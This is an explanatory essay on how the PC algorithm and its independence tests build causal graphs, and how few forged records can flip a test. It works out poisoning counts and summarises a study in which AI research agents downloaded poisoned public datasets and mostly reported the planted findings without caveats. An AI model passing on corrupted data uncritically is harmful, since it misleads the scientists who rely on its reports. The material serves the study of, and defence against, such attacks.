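# Independence tests as a weak point of constraint-based causal discovery under adversarial data

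## How independence tests become a causal graph

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out from data which variables cause which others. Researchers use it when an experiment would be too expensive, too slow or impossible, and they already have observational data, such as hospital files or gene measurements. Constraint-based methods, which are among the oldest families of causal discovery methods, run many independence tests. These are statistical procedures for checking whether two variables are unrelated, either overall or among records with the same values of some other variables. The methods use the results to build a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the medical literature and found 72 studies that had applied causal discovery to medical questions,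 38 of which used a constraint-based method.

Each test compares a number computed from a finite set of records with a threshold. Anyone who can add, alter or hide some of the records can change that number, and so has a way to choose parts of the graph. How much they can achieve depends on what the tests compute and how the algorithm uses each result, both of which are simple enough to follow by hand.

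### Causal graphs

A directed acyclic graph consists of variables and arrows between pairs of them, with no path along the arrows from a variable back to itself. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain that an arrow X → Y means that, with every other variable in the graph held fixed, X and Y will vary together if someone forces X to vary, but not if someone forces Y to vary. The variables with arrows into Y are its parents, and the variables reachable from Y by following the arrows are its descendants.

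The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter together produce the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. The causal graph of the grill therefore contains the chain knob → gas level → flame. Over many evenings the knob setting and the flame vary together, but among evenings with the same gas level, the knob setting doesn't help predict the flame. Statisticians call comparing records that share a variable's value conditioning on that variable. If the grill also had a thermometer in its lid, the graph would contain the fork thermometer ← flame → meat. The thermometer reading and the meat would be related overall but unrelated among evenings with the same flame.

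The flame is also a collider, a variable with arrows pointing into it from two others (gas level → flame ← igniter). Conditioning on a collider creates a dependence instead of removing one. Gas level and igniter may be unrelated over all evenings, but among evenings without a flame, if the gas was on, nobody pressed the igniter. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider has the same effect, since meat that stayed raw on the grill is evidence that there was no flame.

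The d-separation rule combines these patterns and applies to graphs of any size. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. S d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them.

The Markov condition is one of two assumptions that connect the graph to the data. Under this condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Equivalently, every d-separation in the graph corresponds to an independence in the distribution. For the chain X → Y → Z, the joint probability P(x, y, z) is then P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y). Dividing by P(y) gives P(x, z | y) = P(x | y) P(z | y), so X and Z are independent given Y.

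Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the distribution comes from a d-separation in the graph. Without it, we could not infer a missing arrow from an independence. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) gives a case in which it fails. X raises Y by α per unit, Y raises Z by β per unit, and X also acts on Z directly with strength −αβ. The two effects cancel, so X and Z are independent although X causes Z along two routes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the coefficients that cancel in this way in linear models form a set of measure zero, so a random draw would almost never hit one. That is some reassurance when the data arise naturally, but much less when somebody with a stake in the result has chosen some of the values.

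Even with both assumptions and unlimited data, the directions of the arrows may remain undetermined. Because P(x) P(y | x) equals P(y) P(x | y), the formula for the chain X → Y → Z, P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y), can be rewritten as P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y), which is the formula for the fork X ← Y → Z. A further rewriting gives the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z, so the three graphs fit exactly the same distributions. The collider X → Y ← Z differs because it makes X and Z independent overall but dependent given Y.

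Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two directed acyclic graphs imply the same independences if and only if they have the same skeleton (the graph without its arrowheads) and the same unshielded colliders (colliders whose two parents have no edge between them). Graphs that share both form a Markov equivalence class. Researchers draw the class as one graph, the completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG), which has an arrow where the direction is the same in every member and a plain line where it differs. Stronger assumptions can narrow the class. For instance, if the equations are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, every arrow can be determined, but only by using more than the independences among the variables themselves.

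### The PC algorithm

The best-known constraint-based algorithm is PC, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It relies on a theorem from *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, the book in which Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines set out the approach. By this theorem, two variables share an edge under faithfulness if and only if they are dependent given every possible set of the other variables. PC can therefore delete an edge once it finds a single set that makes the pair independent.

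1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line.
2. Test every pair for independence without conditioning on anything. Where the test accepts independence, delete the line and store the empty set as the pair's separating set.
3. Test each pair that still has a line given one other variable, drawn from the current neighbours of either member. At the first accepted independence, delete the line and store the variable as the separating set. Go on to sets of two variables, then three, until no variable has enough neighbours left to fill a set. The remaining lines are the skeleton.
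4. Find every triple A – B – C in which A and C have no line between them. If B is not in the stored separating set of A and C, turn the triple into A → B ← C.
5. Add further arrowheads wherever the opposite direction would create a new unshielded collider or a cycle.

Starting with small sets in step 3 and growing them greatly reduces the number of tests. An earlier algorithm tried every subset of the other variables, which for 20 variables means 262,144 sets for each of 190 pairs. PC needs to try only sets of current neighbours. If any set separates two variables, the parents of one of them also do, and those parents remain among its current neighbours as long as the test results are correct. In a sparse graph, PC removes most neighbours early, so few large sets remain to try.

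Step 4 uses the stored sets to infer the direction of edges. If B is the middle of a chain or fork, the path through B stays open unless the conditioning set includes B, so any set that separates A from C must contain B. If B is a collider, including it would open the path, so no separating set can contain it. The algorithm therefore points the arrows from A and C into B when the stored set that separated them does not contain B.

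Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, list the three rules behind step 5:

- If A → B – C and A and C have no edge between them, then B → C, since the other direction would make B a new collider.
- If A → B → C and there is a line A – C, then A → C, since the other direction would close a cycle.
- If there is a line A – D, and the two chains A – B → D and A – C → D exist with no edge between B and C, then A → D.

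Meek (2013; first published in 1995) proved in *Causal Inference and Causal Explanation with Background Knowledge* that these rules find every arrowhead that all members of the class share. A fourth rule is needed only when the analyst also supplies edge directions known from other sources.

Glymour and colleagues run the procedure on four variables whose true graph is X → Z ← Y and Z → W. Step 2 removes the line X – Y because X and Y are independent without conditioning, so their separating set is empty. Step 3 removes X – W and Y – W because X and Y are each independent of W given Z. The three remaining lines all meet at Z. Since Z is not in the separating set of X and Y, step 4 gives X → Z ← Y. The line Z – W must then point away from Z, because W → Z would form a new collider with X → Z. PC has now recovered the whole graph, using a rule rather than a test of direction to orient Z → W.

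FCI (Fast Causal Inference), the other widely used algorithm of this family, allows for common causes that are missing from the data. It runs further tests after PC's and marks each end of an edge as an arrowhead, a tail or undetermined. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013) showed in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* that FCI can also handle records that were sampled selectively, though its output is then generally less informative.

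Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines give four conditions for PC's guarantee. The variables must include every common cause of two or more of them (causal sufficiency), all units in the population must have the same causal relations, the distribution must be faithful to an acyclic graph, and the statistical decisions must be correct. Forged records directly violate the requirement of shared causal relations, because no causal process produced them. Averin and colleagues call the assumption of correct decisions arguably the most fragile in practice, and point out that the analyst controls the accuracy of the tests through the choice of test, the threshold and the sample size. When the data are adversarial, the adversary also has some control over that accuracy.

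The PC algorithm permanently deletes an edge if a single test accepts independence, and keeps it only if every test on it finds dependence. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2007), in *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm*, stress that all the statistical inference happens while PC builds the skeleton. The orientation steps then apply fixed rules to the test results without returning to the data, so one wrong result can cause errors well beyond the pair of variables tested.

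### What a test computes

A test starts from the null hypothesis that X and Y are independent, perhaps given a set S. It computes a test statistic from the data, which grows as the data depart from what independence predicts. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one obtained if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. The analyst chooses a significance level α in advance, often 5%, and rejects independence if the p-value is at or below α. PC treats a failure to reject as acceptance of independence.

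An independence test can make a false rejection, where it indicates dependence that isn't there, or a false acceptance, where it misses a real dependence. The analyst accepts a chance α of false rejection. The test's power is its probability of detecting a dependence of a given size, and it falls as samples get smaller. In PC, a false rejection tends to leave a false edge in the graph, and a false acceptance removes a true one.

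*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that a p-value above 5% does not show that the null hypothesis is true, since the same data may fit many other hypotheses just as well. PC infers independence from a large p-value each time it deletes an edge, which is justified only if the sample is large enough to have revealed any dependence that matters. The paper also explains that a small p-value casts doubt on the whole set of assumptions behind the test, including those about how the data were generated, without showing which one failed. A small p-value may therefore come from real dependence between X and Y or from a handful of planted records.

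For continuous variables the usual choice is Fisher's z-test. It begins with the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. To condition on a variable S, it uses the partial correlation, which removes the part of the relation that runs through S:

r(X,Y | S) = [r(X,Y) − r(X,S) · r(Y,S)] / √[(1 − r(X,S)²) · (1 − r(Y,S)²)]

For larger sets the analyst applies the formula repeatedly, one variable at a time. Fisher's transformation then turns the result into a quantity whose spread hardly depends on the true correlation:

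z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With n records and |S| variables in the conditioning set, the test statistic is √(n − |S| − 3) · |z|. The test rejects independence if the statistic exceeds the two-sided critical value of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.96 at the 5% level. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence. In other distributions, two variables can be conditionally dependent even when their partial correlation is zero, and Fisher's test can miss this dependence because it only measures partial correlation.

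For categories, such as smoker or non-smoker, the standard tool is the chi-squared test on a contingency table, a table of how many records show each combination of values. Write n(x,y,s) for the number of records with X = x, Y = y and S = s. If X and Y were independent given S, the expected count in that cell would be

m(x,y,s) = n(x,s) · n(y,s) / n(s)

and the test adds up the squared gaps between the actual and expected counts:

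χ² = Σ [n(x,y,s) − m(x,y,s)]² / m(x,y,s)

The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, with (number of X categories − 1) × (number of Y categories − 1) degrees of freedom for each value of S. Suppose 400 records split evenly on each of two yes-or-no variables. Independence predicts 100 records in each of the four cells, but the actual counts are 115, 85, 85 and 115. Each cell contributes 15²/100 = 2.25, so χ² = 9.0. This exceeds 3.84, the threshold for one degree of freedom at the 5% level, so the test rejects independence. Some analysts prefer a related statistic, G² = 2 Σ n(x,y,s) ln[n(x,y,s) / m(x,y,s)], which has the same threshold and is proportional to an information-theoretic measure of conditional dependence.

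PC applies one significance level, α, to all its tests. Colombo and Maathuis note that α then acts as a tuning parameter and that smaller values tend to give graphs with fewer edges.

### A chain by hand

Take a true chain X → Y → Z with Gaussian variables, in which the correlation is 0.6 between X and Y and 0.5 between Y and Z. The chain implies a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 between X and Z. Suppose that a sample of 500 records gives 0.60, 0.50 and 0.32. The partial correlation of X and Z given Y is then (0.32 − 0.30) / √(0.64 × 0.75), or about 0.03. PC, with Fisher's test at the 5% level, obtains these answers:

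| Pair | Conditioning set | Correlation | Statistic | Decision at 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | none | 0.60 | 15.5 | dependent, keep line |
| Y, Z | none | 0.50 | 12.2 | dependent, keep line |
| X, Z | none | 0.32 | 7.4 | dependent, keep line |
| X, Y | Z | 0.54 | 13.3 | dependent, keep line |
| X, Z | Y | 0.03 | 0.64 | independent, delete line, store {Y} |
| Y, Z | X | 0.41 | 9.6 | dependent, keep line |

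All six answers are correct. After the last test no variable has enough neighbours for a conditioning set of two, so the search stops with the skeleton X – Y – Z. X and Z are not joined, and their separating set contains Y, so Y is not a collider and step 4 adds no arrowheads. Step 5 adds none either, since each of its rules needs at least one existing arrowhead. PC returns X – Y – Z, which represents the true chain, the reversed chain and the fork. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the three.

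## What finite data let a test decide

The chain X → Y → Z was easy for PC because its weakest real dependence gave a statistic of 7.4 against a threshold of 1.96, so sampling noise was very unlikely to change an answer. In many datasets, a dependence is weak, the conditioning set is large, or two effects almost cancel. The statistic then lands near or below the threshold, and chance decides the result even when no one has tampered with the data. The smaller the test's margin, which is the distance between the statistic and the threshold, the less data an attacker has to change to flip the result.

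### The detection limit

Because PC treats a failure to reject as independence, it also deletes real edges when the sample is too small to detect them. With no conditioning variables, Fisher's statistic exceeds 1.96 when |z| exceeds 1.96/√(n − 3). For weak correlations z is almost equal to r, so the smallest correlation the test can detect, its detection limit, is about 1.96/√n. This limit is about 0.20 for 100 records, 0.088 for 500 and 0.02 for 10,000, and halving it takes four times as many records.

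Suppose two variables have a true correlation of 0.1 and the sample has 500 records. Fisher's transformation turns 0.1 into 0.1003, and multiplying by √497 gives an expected statistic of 2.24. The statistic has a standard deviation of 1 across samples, so it falls below 1.96 in about 39% of them. In those samples PC deletes a real edge. Cutting the miss rate to 20% would take about 780 records, and cutting it to 5% would take about 1,300.

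These figures are for a single test, but PC usually runs several tests on an edge and deletes it if any one of them fails to reject independence. If five tests each miss a real dependence 5% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, PC deletes the edge 23% of the time. In practice the errors overlap because the tests use the same records, so the rate is usually between 5% and 23%.

Correct deletions have narrow margins too. When two variables really are independent, Fisher's statistic behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, which averages 0.8 and is never more than 1.96 below the threshold. The value of 0.64 for X and Z given Y in the chain was typical. More data widens the margins of true edges, because the statistic of a real dependence grows with √n, but the margin of a true independence stays the same. Measured as a correlation, that margin shrinks. With 500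 records, a shift of at most 0.088 in the sample correlation is enough to reverse a correct finding of independence, and with 50,000 records a shift of 0.009 is enough.

### Larger conditioning sets

PC conditions on more variables as it proceeds, and Averin and colleagues note that most tests lose power sharply as the conditioning set grows. With Fisher's test, part of the loss comes from the factor √(n − |S| − 3). That part is small in a large sample, and in the 500-record example ten conditioning variables raise the miss rate from 39% to 40%. But in a sample of 50 records with a partial correlation of 0.4, the miss rate is 17% with no conditioning variables, 27% with ten and 40% with twenty.

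Conditioning can also change the partial correlation itself. In the chain, the correlation of Y and Z fell from 0.50 to 0.41 once PC conditioned on X, because X carries some of the same information as Y. Conditioning can also strengthen a partial correlation, for instance by removing the noise that other causes add to Y. But PC deletes an edge if even one test fails to reject independence, so the weakest result decides whether the edge stays.

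Tests on categories lose power much faster, because every extra yes-or-no variable in S doubles the number of tables over which the test spreads the records. Take the earlier example of 400 records, where counts of 115 and 85 gave χ² = 9.0, and suppose that the association is equally strong at every value of S:

| Yes-or-no variables in S | Average records per cell | Expected χ² | Threshold at 5% | Approximate power |
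|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 3.8 | 85% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 17 | 15.5 | 53% |
| 5 | 3 | 41 | 46.2 | 28% |

The association adds 9 to the expected χ² in every row, but the threshold rises with the degrees of freedom. In the last row, the cells are also so sparse that the chi-squared approximation is unreliable.

False rejections can also become more common as the conditioning set grows. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2025) compared the false-rejection rates of three tests across conditioning sets of different sizes, using simulated linear Gaussian data with 100 and 500 records. They caution that a graph may appear to fit the data better simply because the tests used to check it have small conditioning sets and so falsely reject less often.

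### The Shah–Peters theorem

So far the problem has been a shortage of records, but tests on continuous data have a further limit that no sample size removes. Suppose X, Y and Z have a joint density, and a test at a fixed sample size rejects with probability at most α for every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that the test then also rejects with probability at most α for every distribution in which they are dependent given Z. At the 5% level, rejecting at random one time in twenty would do just as well. Restricting the variables to a bounded range does not help.

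The proof encodes one variable in the digits of another. Suppose X and Y are dependent given Z, and a record has Z = 0.3174 and X = 0.82. Appending the digits of X to those of Z gives a new Z of 0.317482. This changes Z by less than 0.0001, but the new value determines X exactly, so X adds no further information about Y and the two are independent given the new Z. (The proof uses binary digits and adds a little noise to keep the distribution continuous.) The altered data are almost identical to the original, so a test will nearly always give the same result on both. A valid test rejects on the altered data with probability at most α, so it can't reject on the original data more often than that.

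A test could inspect the late digits of Z for hidden copies of X, but Shah and Peters show that at least one way of hiding X would still defeat it. They consider many ways to hide X whose resulting distributions hardly overlap, so no single test can guard against all of them.

The theorem does not apply to tests without a conditioning set. If X and Y are independent, every reshuffling of the Y values among the records is equally likely, so an analyst can get a valid test for any distribution by comparing the statistic with its values on shuffled data. If Z takes only a few values, the analyst can run this test separately within each one. Conditional independence is also testable if the analyst knows how X depends on Z. The theorem applies when Z is continuous, as it is in most of the conditional tests that PC runs on measurements.

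The distributions in the proof are contrived, as if a patient's blood pressure contained their age in its fifth decimal place. The theorem shows that a conditional test can have power only if the analyst rules out some distributions in advance, not that such tests usually fail on real data. Shah and Peters conclude that choosing a test takes knowledge of the domain. An assumption that excludes some distributions may be quite safe for honest measurements, but forged records need not satisfy it.

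### What the tests assume instead

Averin and colleagues sort the tests in common use into six families. Each one makes up for the missing generality with a different assumption:

| Family | What it measures | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Correlation left after removing the linear effect of Z | Jointly Gaussian variables | Misses many nonlinear dependences |
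| Contingency table | Gap between actual and expected counts | Categories, with enough records per cell | Loses power quickly as Z grows |
| Regression | Whether X improves a prediction of Y from Z | The right form of model | A wrong model gives wrong p-values |
| Nearest neighbour | Information that X gives about Y once Z is known, estimated from distances between records | Large samples | Slow, and sensitive to the number of neighbours |
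| Kernel | Similarity in Y among records with similar X, after removing the effect of Z | Smooth relationships and well-chosen settings | Standard version takes time proportional to n³ |
| Machine learning | Mostly the covariance of prediction errors from flexible models | Accurate predictions of X and Y from Z | Little testing inside causal discovery |

The standard kernel test scores how similar each pair of records is, building one n × n matrix of similarities for X and another for Y. It then removes from each matrix the part that Z predicts, leaving K_X and K_Y. Its statistic is T = (1/n) Tr(K_X K_Y), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. T is large when records with similar leftover X values also have similar leftover Y values, so the test can detect curved relationships that Fisher's test misses. The test's false-rejection rate approaches α for each fixed distribution as the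 sample grows, but the number of records needed depends on the distribution.

Shah and Peters propose a test of their own, the generalised covariance measure. The analyst predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, and for each record multiplies the two prediction errors to get R. The statistic is

T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R)

and under independence it approximately follows a standard normal distribution. For this to hold, the two mean squared errors in estimating the regression curves, multiplied together, must shrink faster than 1/n. The two errors enter as a product, so an accurate regression for one variable can make up for a poorer one for the other. The test has a blind spot because it only measures covariance. If X is symmetric around zero given Z, and Y = X², then Y depends completely on X, yet the covariance is zero and the test has no power.

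Shah and Peters also give an example of a test that fails because its assumptions are wrong. Let X = Z · A and Y = Z · B, where Z, A and B are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are independent given Z, but both tend to be far from zero when Z is. The usual test of partial correlation ignores this shared spread. In a large sample its statistic has a standard deviation of √3 instead of 1, so a test at the 5% level falsely rejects about 26% of the time. The generalised covariance measure divides by the actual spread of the products R and keeps its level. When the data are Gaussian, however, it is typically less powerful than a test built for Gaussian data.

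### Effects that nearly cancel

Faithfulness rules out effects that cancel exactly. A finite sample can't distinguish exact cancellation from near cancellation, which has positive probability.

Suppose X raises Y by 0.8 per unit, Y raises Z by 0.5 per unit, and X also lowers Z directly by 0.35 per unit, with independent noise of variance 1 in each variable. The route through Y contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the direct route −0.35, so the covariance of X and Z is 0.05 and their correlation is about 0.045. With 500 records, the expected value of Fisher's statistic is 1.0, and the test misses the dependence 83% of the time. When it does, PC deletes the edge between X and Z in its first round. Conditioning on Y would have given a partial correlation of −0.26 and a statistic of about 6. The first test would need about 3,900 records to have an 80% chance of detecting the dependence.

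In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012; first published in 2003), Zhang and Spirtes proposed an assumption that excludes such cases. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if, whenever a set S fails to d-separate two variables, their partial correlation given S is larger than λ in absolute value. With λ = 0 this is ordinary faithfulness.

In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) estimated how often the assumption holds by generating 10,000 random graphs for each setting and drawing the strength of each arrow uniformly between −1 and 1. The table gives their results for graphs of ten variables with two neighbours each on average, along with the sample size at which each λ would equal the detection limit.

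| λ | Records at which λ is the detection limit | Share of graphs that violate λ-strong-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 380 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 38,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 3.8 million | about 70% |

Even with 3.8 million uncorrupted records, about seven in ten of these small, sparse graphs contain at least one real dependence that a test would miss at least half the time.

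Some violations come from weak arrows and others from cancellation, in proportions that depend on the shape of the graph. In a tree, only one path connects any two variables, so nothing can cancel. Uhler and colleagues proved that the share of violations in a tree with p variables is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1), which is 9% for ten variables and λ = 0.01. For the same number of variables and the same λ, their lower bound is 37% if the skeleton is a single loop, and above 99.9% if one variable affects another through eight parallel intermediates. Requiring every arrow to be strong greatly reduced violations in trees but made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel routes, where large effects can cancel as easily as small ones.

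These figures overstate the trouble for PC, partly because they count every conditioning set and PC doesn't try them all. When Uhler and colleagues counted only true edges and conditioning sets no larger than the greatest number of neighbours any variable has, the shares fell slightly. Missing one dependence also doesn't necessarily spoil the whole graph. The figures also assume that arrow strengths are drawn uniformly. Strengths concentrated near zero would give more violations, and strengths near −1 and 1 fewer.

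### Consistency, pointwise and uniform

The natural objection is that all of these errors disappear with enough data. Kalisch and Bühlmann proved a theorem to that effect for the skeleton that PC finds, under four conditions:

- The variables are jointly Gaussian and faithful to the graph.
- The number of variables grows no faster than some power of n.
- The largest number of neighbours of any variable is at most of order n^(1−b), for some b between 0 and 1.
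- Every nonzero partial correlation is at least c in absolute value, where c may shrink as n grows but more slowly than n^(−b/2), and all of them stay below some fixed number less than 1.

The probability that PC finds the right skeleton then approaches 1 for some sequence of significance levels that falls towards zero. Kalisch and Bühlmann use α = 2[1 − Φ(√n · c/2)], where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This puts the cut-off halfway between zero and the smallest true nonzero partial correlation. In one of their simulated comparisons, 91% of the edges that PC found were correct, a much higher share than for two rival methods. However, they drew all arrow strengths between 0.1 and 1. When all effects are positive, two routes between a pair of variables cannot cancel in a marginal test, though they can in a conditional one.

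The analyst doesn't know c, the smallest real partial correlation. If c is 0.1 and there are 5,000 records, the formula gives a cut-off at a correlation of 0.05 and a level of 0.0004, and both kinds of error are very rare. If c is 0.02 instead, the same cut-off misses that correlation 98% of the time, and collecting more records without changing the cut-off makes a miss more certain.

For a fixed graph and a fixed distribution, Kalisch and Bühlmann do not need c, because the level α = 2[1 − Φ(D√(n/log n))] works for any positive constant D once n is large enough. But the theorem does not specify how large n must be. With D = 1 and a million records, PC would still delete every edge with a sample partial correlation below about 0.26, and the cut-off would not reach 0.1 until there were about 10^43 records. A smaller D lowers the cut-off, but how small it has to be depends on the unknown graph.

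Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) made this distinction precise in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*. A procedure is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution, its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if its highest probability of error across all allowed distributions goes to zero, leaving aside effects too small to matter. Only uniform consistency lets an analyst name a large enough sample size without knowing the truth.

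Suppose an exposure X and an outcome Y have a common cause Z that nobody recorded. Under faithfulness, there are pointwise consistent tests of whether X affects Y, but no uniformly consistent ones. For example, with all variables standardized, let Z raise X by 0.9, X raise Y by 0.72 and Z lower Y by 0.8. The correlation of X and Y is then 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, although X has a large effect on Y. Faithfulness excludes this exact case but allows Z to lower Y by 0.79, which leaves a correlation of 0.009. A test would need about 47,000 records to have an even chance of detecting that correlation. For any larger sample, a value still closer to 0.8 would again make the correlation too small to detect reliably.

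Zhang and Spirtes point out that the failure persists when researchers have recorded every common cause but don't know the variables' time order, which is PC's usual situation. Knowing the order makes the problem much easier. In the three-variable example above, the analyst would only have to test each possible arrow given the earlier variables, and would have found the effect of X on Z immediately. Robins and colleagues note that randomised experiments also allow uniformly consistent tests. But even when all the confounders are recorded, if Z is continuous or its number of categories grows with the sample, no uniformly consistent test of independence given Z exists without assumptions about smoothness or structure.

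Robins and colleagues acknowledge controversy over how much this matters for observational research. A Bayesian with any fixed smooth prior will eventually reach the right answer. If the prior changes with the sample size, convergence depends on how probable hidden confounding is relative to the sample size.

One repair is to assume λ-strong-faithfulness for some fixed λ. Zhang and Spirtes proved that tests of partial correlation, combined as PC combines them, are then uniformly consistent. But most of the random graphs in Uhler and colleagues' simulations violated this assumption. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) replaces it with a weaker one. Roughly, wherever three variables are all joined to one another, the relevant partial correlations between two of them must be at least k times the direct effect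 between those two. A small partial correlation then implies a small effect. The near-cancelling example satisfies this condition for k = 0.1 and violates it for k = 0.2.

Spirtes and Zhang's procedure, a more cautious variant of PC, treats a deleted edge as only apparently absent until further checks confirm it, and marks a triple as ambiguous when the tests disagree about a collider. Under the weaker assumption, its uniform guarantee covers the sizes of effects but not the complete graph, so it may miss edges with small effects. Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether the weaker assumption is much more likely to hold, or whether the changes make the results much more accurate in practice. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects Under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2021) extends the result to distributions that need not be Gaussian, but leaves open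 whether it holds when there are unrecorded common causes. All of these guarantees assume that the records are independent draws from a single distribution, and forged records violate that assumption.

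## How few records flip one test

Data poisoning means inserting or altering records so that an analysis reaches the result the attacker wants. To flip a single test, the attacker only has to move its statistic across its rejection threshold. For Fisher's test and the chi-squared test, simple arithmetic gives the number of records needed.

### What an adversary can do

In Peter Huber's mixture model from the 1960s, the adversary can only add records, and must do it without seeing the others. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, describes the result as a dataset in which a fixed share of the records comes from a distribution the adversary chooses and the rest are honest draws. Kamath also defines a stronger adversary, who inspects all n honest records and then replaces some of them with anything. The corruption budget r is the maximum number of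 records an adversary may change, and is unrelated to the correlation r(X,Y).

Some adversaries can't forge data. If every sensor signs its readings with a cryptographic key, an invented or altered reading fails the signature check, and a later audit of medical records could expose changed entries. An adversary who passes the data on can still leave values out, which *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) calls adversarial missingness. The adversary in that paper holds many true records, and hands over some complete and others with chosen values blanked out. The analyst may employ an auditor who could compare the fitted model with independent data, so the adversary has to keep the model close to the truth. The adversary also has to leave few enough gaps that the analyst doesn't reject the dataset.

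An attacker can create a dependence by lifting the statistic of an independent pair above the threshold, or hide one by pulling the statistic of a dependent pair below it. Flipping one test is enough to remove a true edge, but to add a false one the attacker has to flip every test that would otherwise delete it. Both attacks require a rough idea of the variables' averages and spreads and of the significance level. To hide a dependence, it also helps to know how strong it is.

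### Poisoned datasets and AI research agents

An attacker doesn't need access to an analyst's own files if the analyst takes data from public repositories. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested this kind of attack on AI agents that find and analyse data for scientists. They took real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination, traffic stops and the safety of driverless cars, and made two poisoned versions of each, one that contradicted what the original data showed and one that exaggerated it. They altered columns, invented rows, wrote misleading documentation and uploaded the results to four data-sharing platforms. For example, immigration and fertility rates were not strongly correlated in the original European data, but they were in the poisoned versions.

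Three agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then received research prompts that did not mention any dataset. Newer models have since succeeded all three. One author poisoned the data and another independently wrote the prompts. Each combination of agent, topic, poisoned version and prompt wording ran five times, for 450 runs.

The agents downloaded the poisoned dataset in 84% of the runs. In just under 50% they reported poisoned findings without caveats, and in another 10% they did so with reservations or after noticing some irregularity. They flagged a problem with the data in only 6% of the runs, and usually attributed it to honest error. The share of runs with poisoned findings and no caveats ranged from 31% for the GPT-5.5 agent to 62% for the Gemini agent. Prompts that demanded a critical analysis lowered the share of runs with a poisoned conclusion from 61% to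 27%. Much of that drop came from agents not downloading the dataset, and those that did download it were no better at recognising that it was poisoned.

In a second set of runs, telling the agents to audit where each dataset came from cut the rate of success without caveats to zero, although they still used the poisoned data in 40% of the audited runs. The researchers kept their datasets in private repositories and used software that made them look public to the agents, so it is uncertain how often an ordinary search would find such a dataset. They also set no limit on how much of the data they could change, and none of their prompts asked for causal discovery. The experiment shows how bad data can reach an analysis, but not how few bad records would be enough to flip a test.

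### The price of a false correlation

The counts that follow are calculations for idealised data, not results of attacks that somebody carried out. Suppose an analyst has n records of two variables, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, and their sample correlation is exactly zero. The correlation is the sum of the products xy, divided by the square root of the sum of x² times the sum of y². The honest records contribute 0 to the sum of products and n to each sum of squares. A planted record at (c, c), which is c standard deviations above average on both variables, adds c² to all three sums. After k such records the correlation is

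r(X,Y) = kc² / (n + kc²)

The planted records also shift the averages slightly, which the attacker can avoid by placing half of them at (−c, −c).

With 10,000 records, the test at the 5% level rejects independence once the correlation exceeds 0.0196. If both values in each planted record lie c = 3 standard deviations from the mean, 22 records give a correlation of 0.0194 and 23 give 0.0203, so the attacker needs 23, or 0.23% of the data. At c = 2, the attacker needs 50. A single record at c = 15 is also enough, since 225/10,225 = 0.022, but it would stand out in any plot. The individual values in the 23 records would not stand out, because about 27 of 10,000 Gaussian values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean anyway, though it is unusual for two such values to occur in the same record.

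A stricter significance level gives limited protection. At the 0.1% level, the threshold is a correlation of about 0.033, and the attacker needs 38 records instead of 23. The stricter level also makes real dependences easier to hide, because they exceed the threshold by less.

Each planted record adds about c²/n to the correlation and about c²/√n to Fisher's statistic, so flipping a test takes about m√n/c² records, where m is the distance from the statistic to its critical value. In the 500-record chain X → Y → Z, the test of X and Z given Y had a statistic of 0.64, which is 1.32 below the critical value of 1.96. At c = 3, the estimate is 1.32 × 22.4 / 9 = 3.3, so the attacker needs four records.

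Because this is a conditional test, c measures how far X and Z lie from the values that Y predicts for them. In the chain, a record with an average Y has c = 3 if X is 2.4 and Z is 2.6 ordinary standard deviations above the mean. Four such records raise the statistic from 0.64 to 2.1. PC then keeps the line X – Z, which it would otherwise have deleted, because the only other test of that pair already found dependence.

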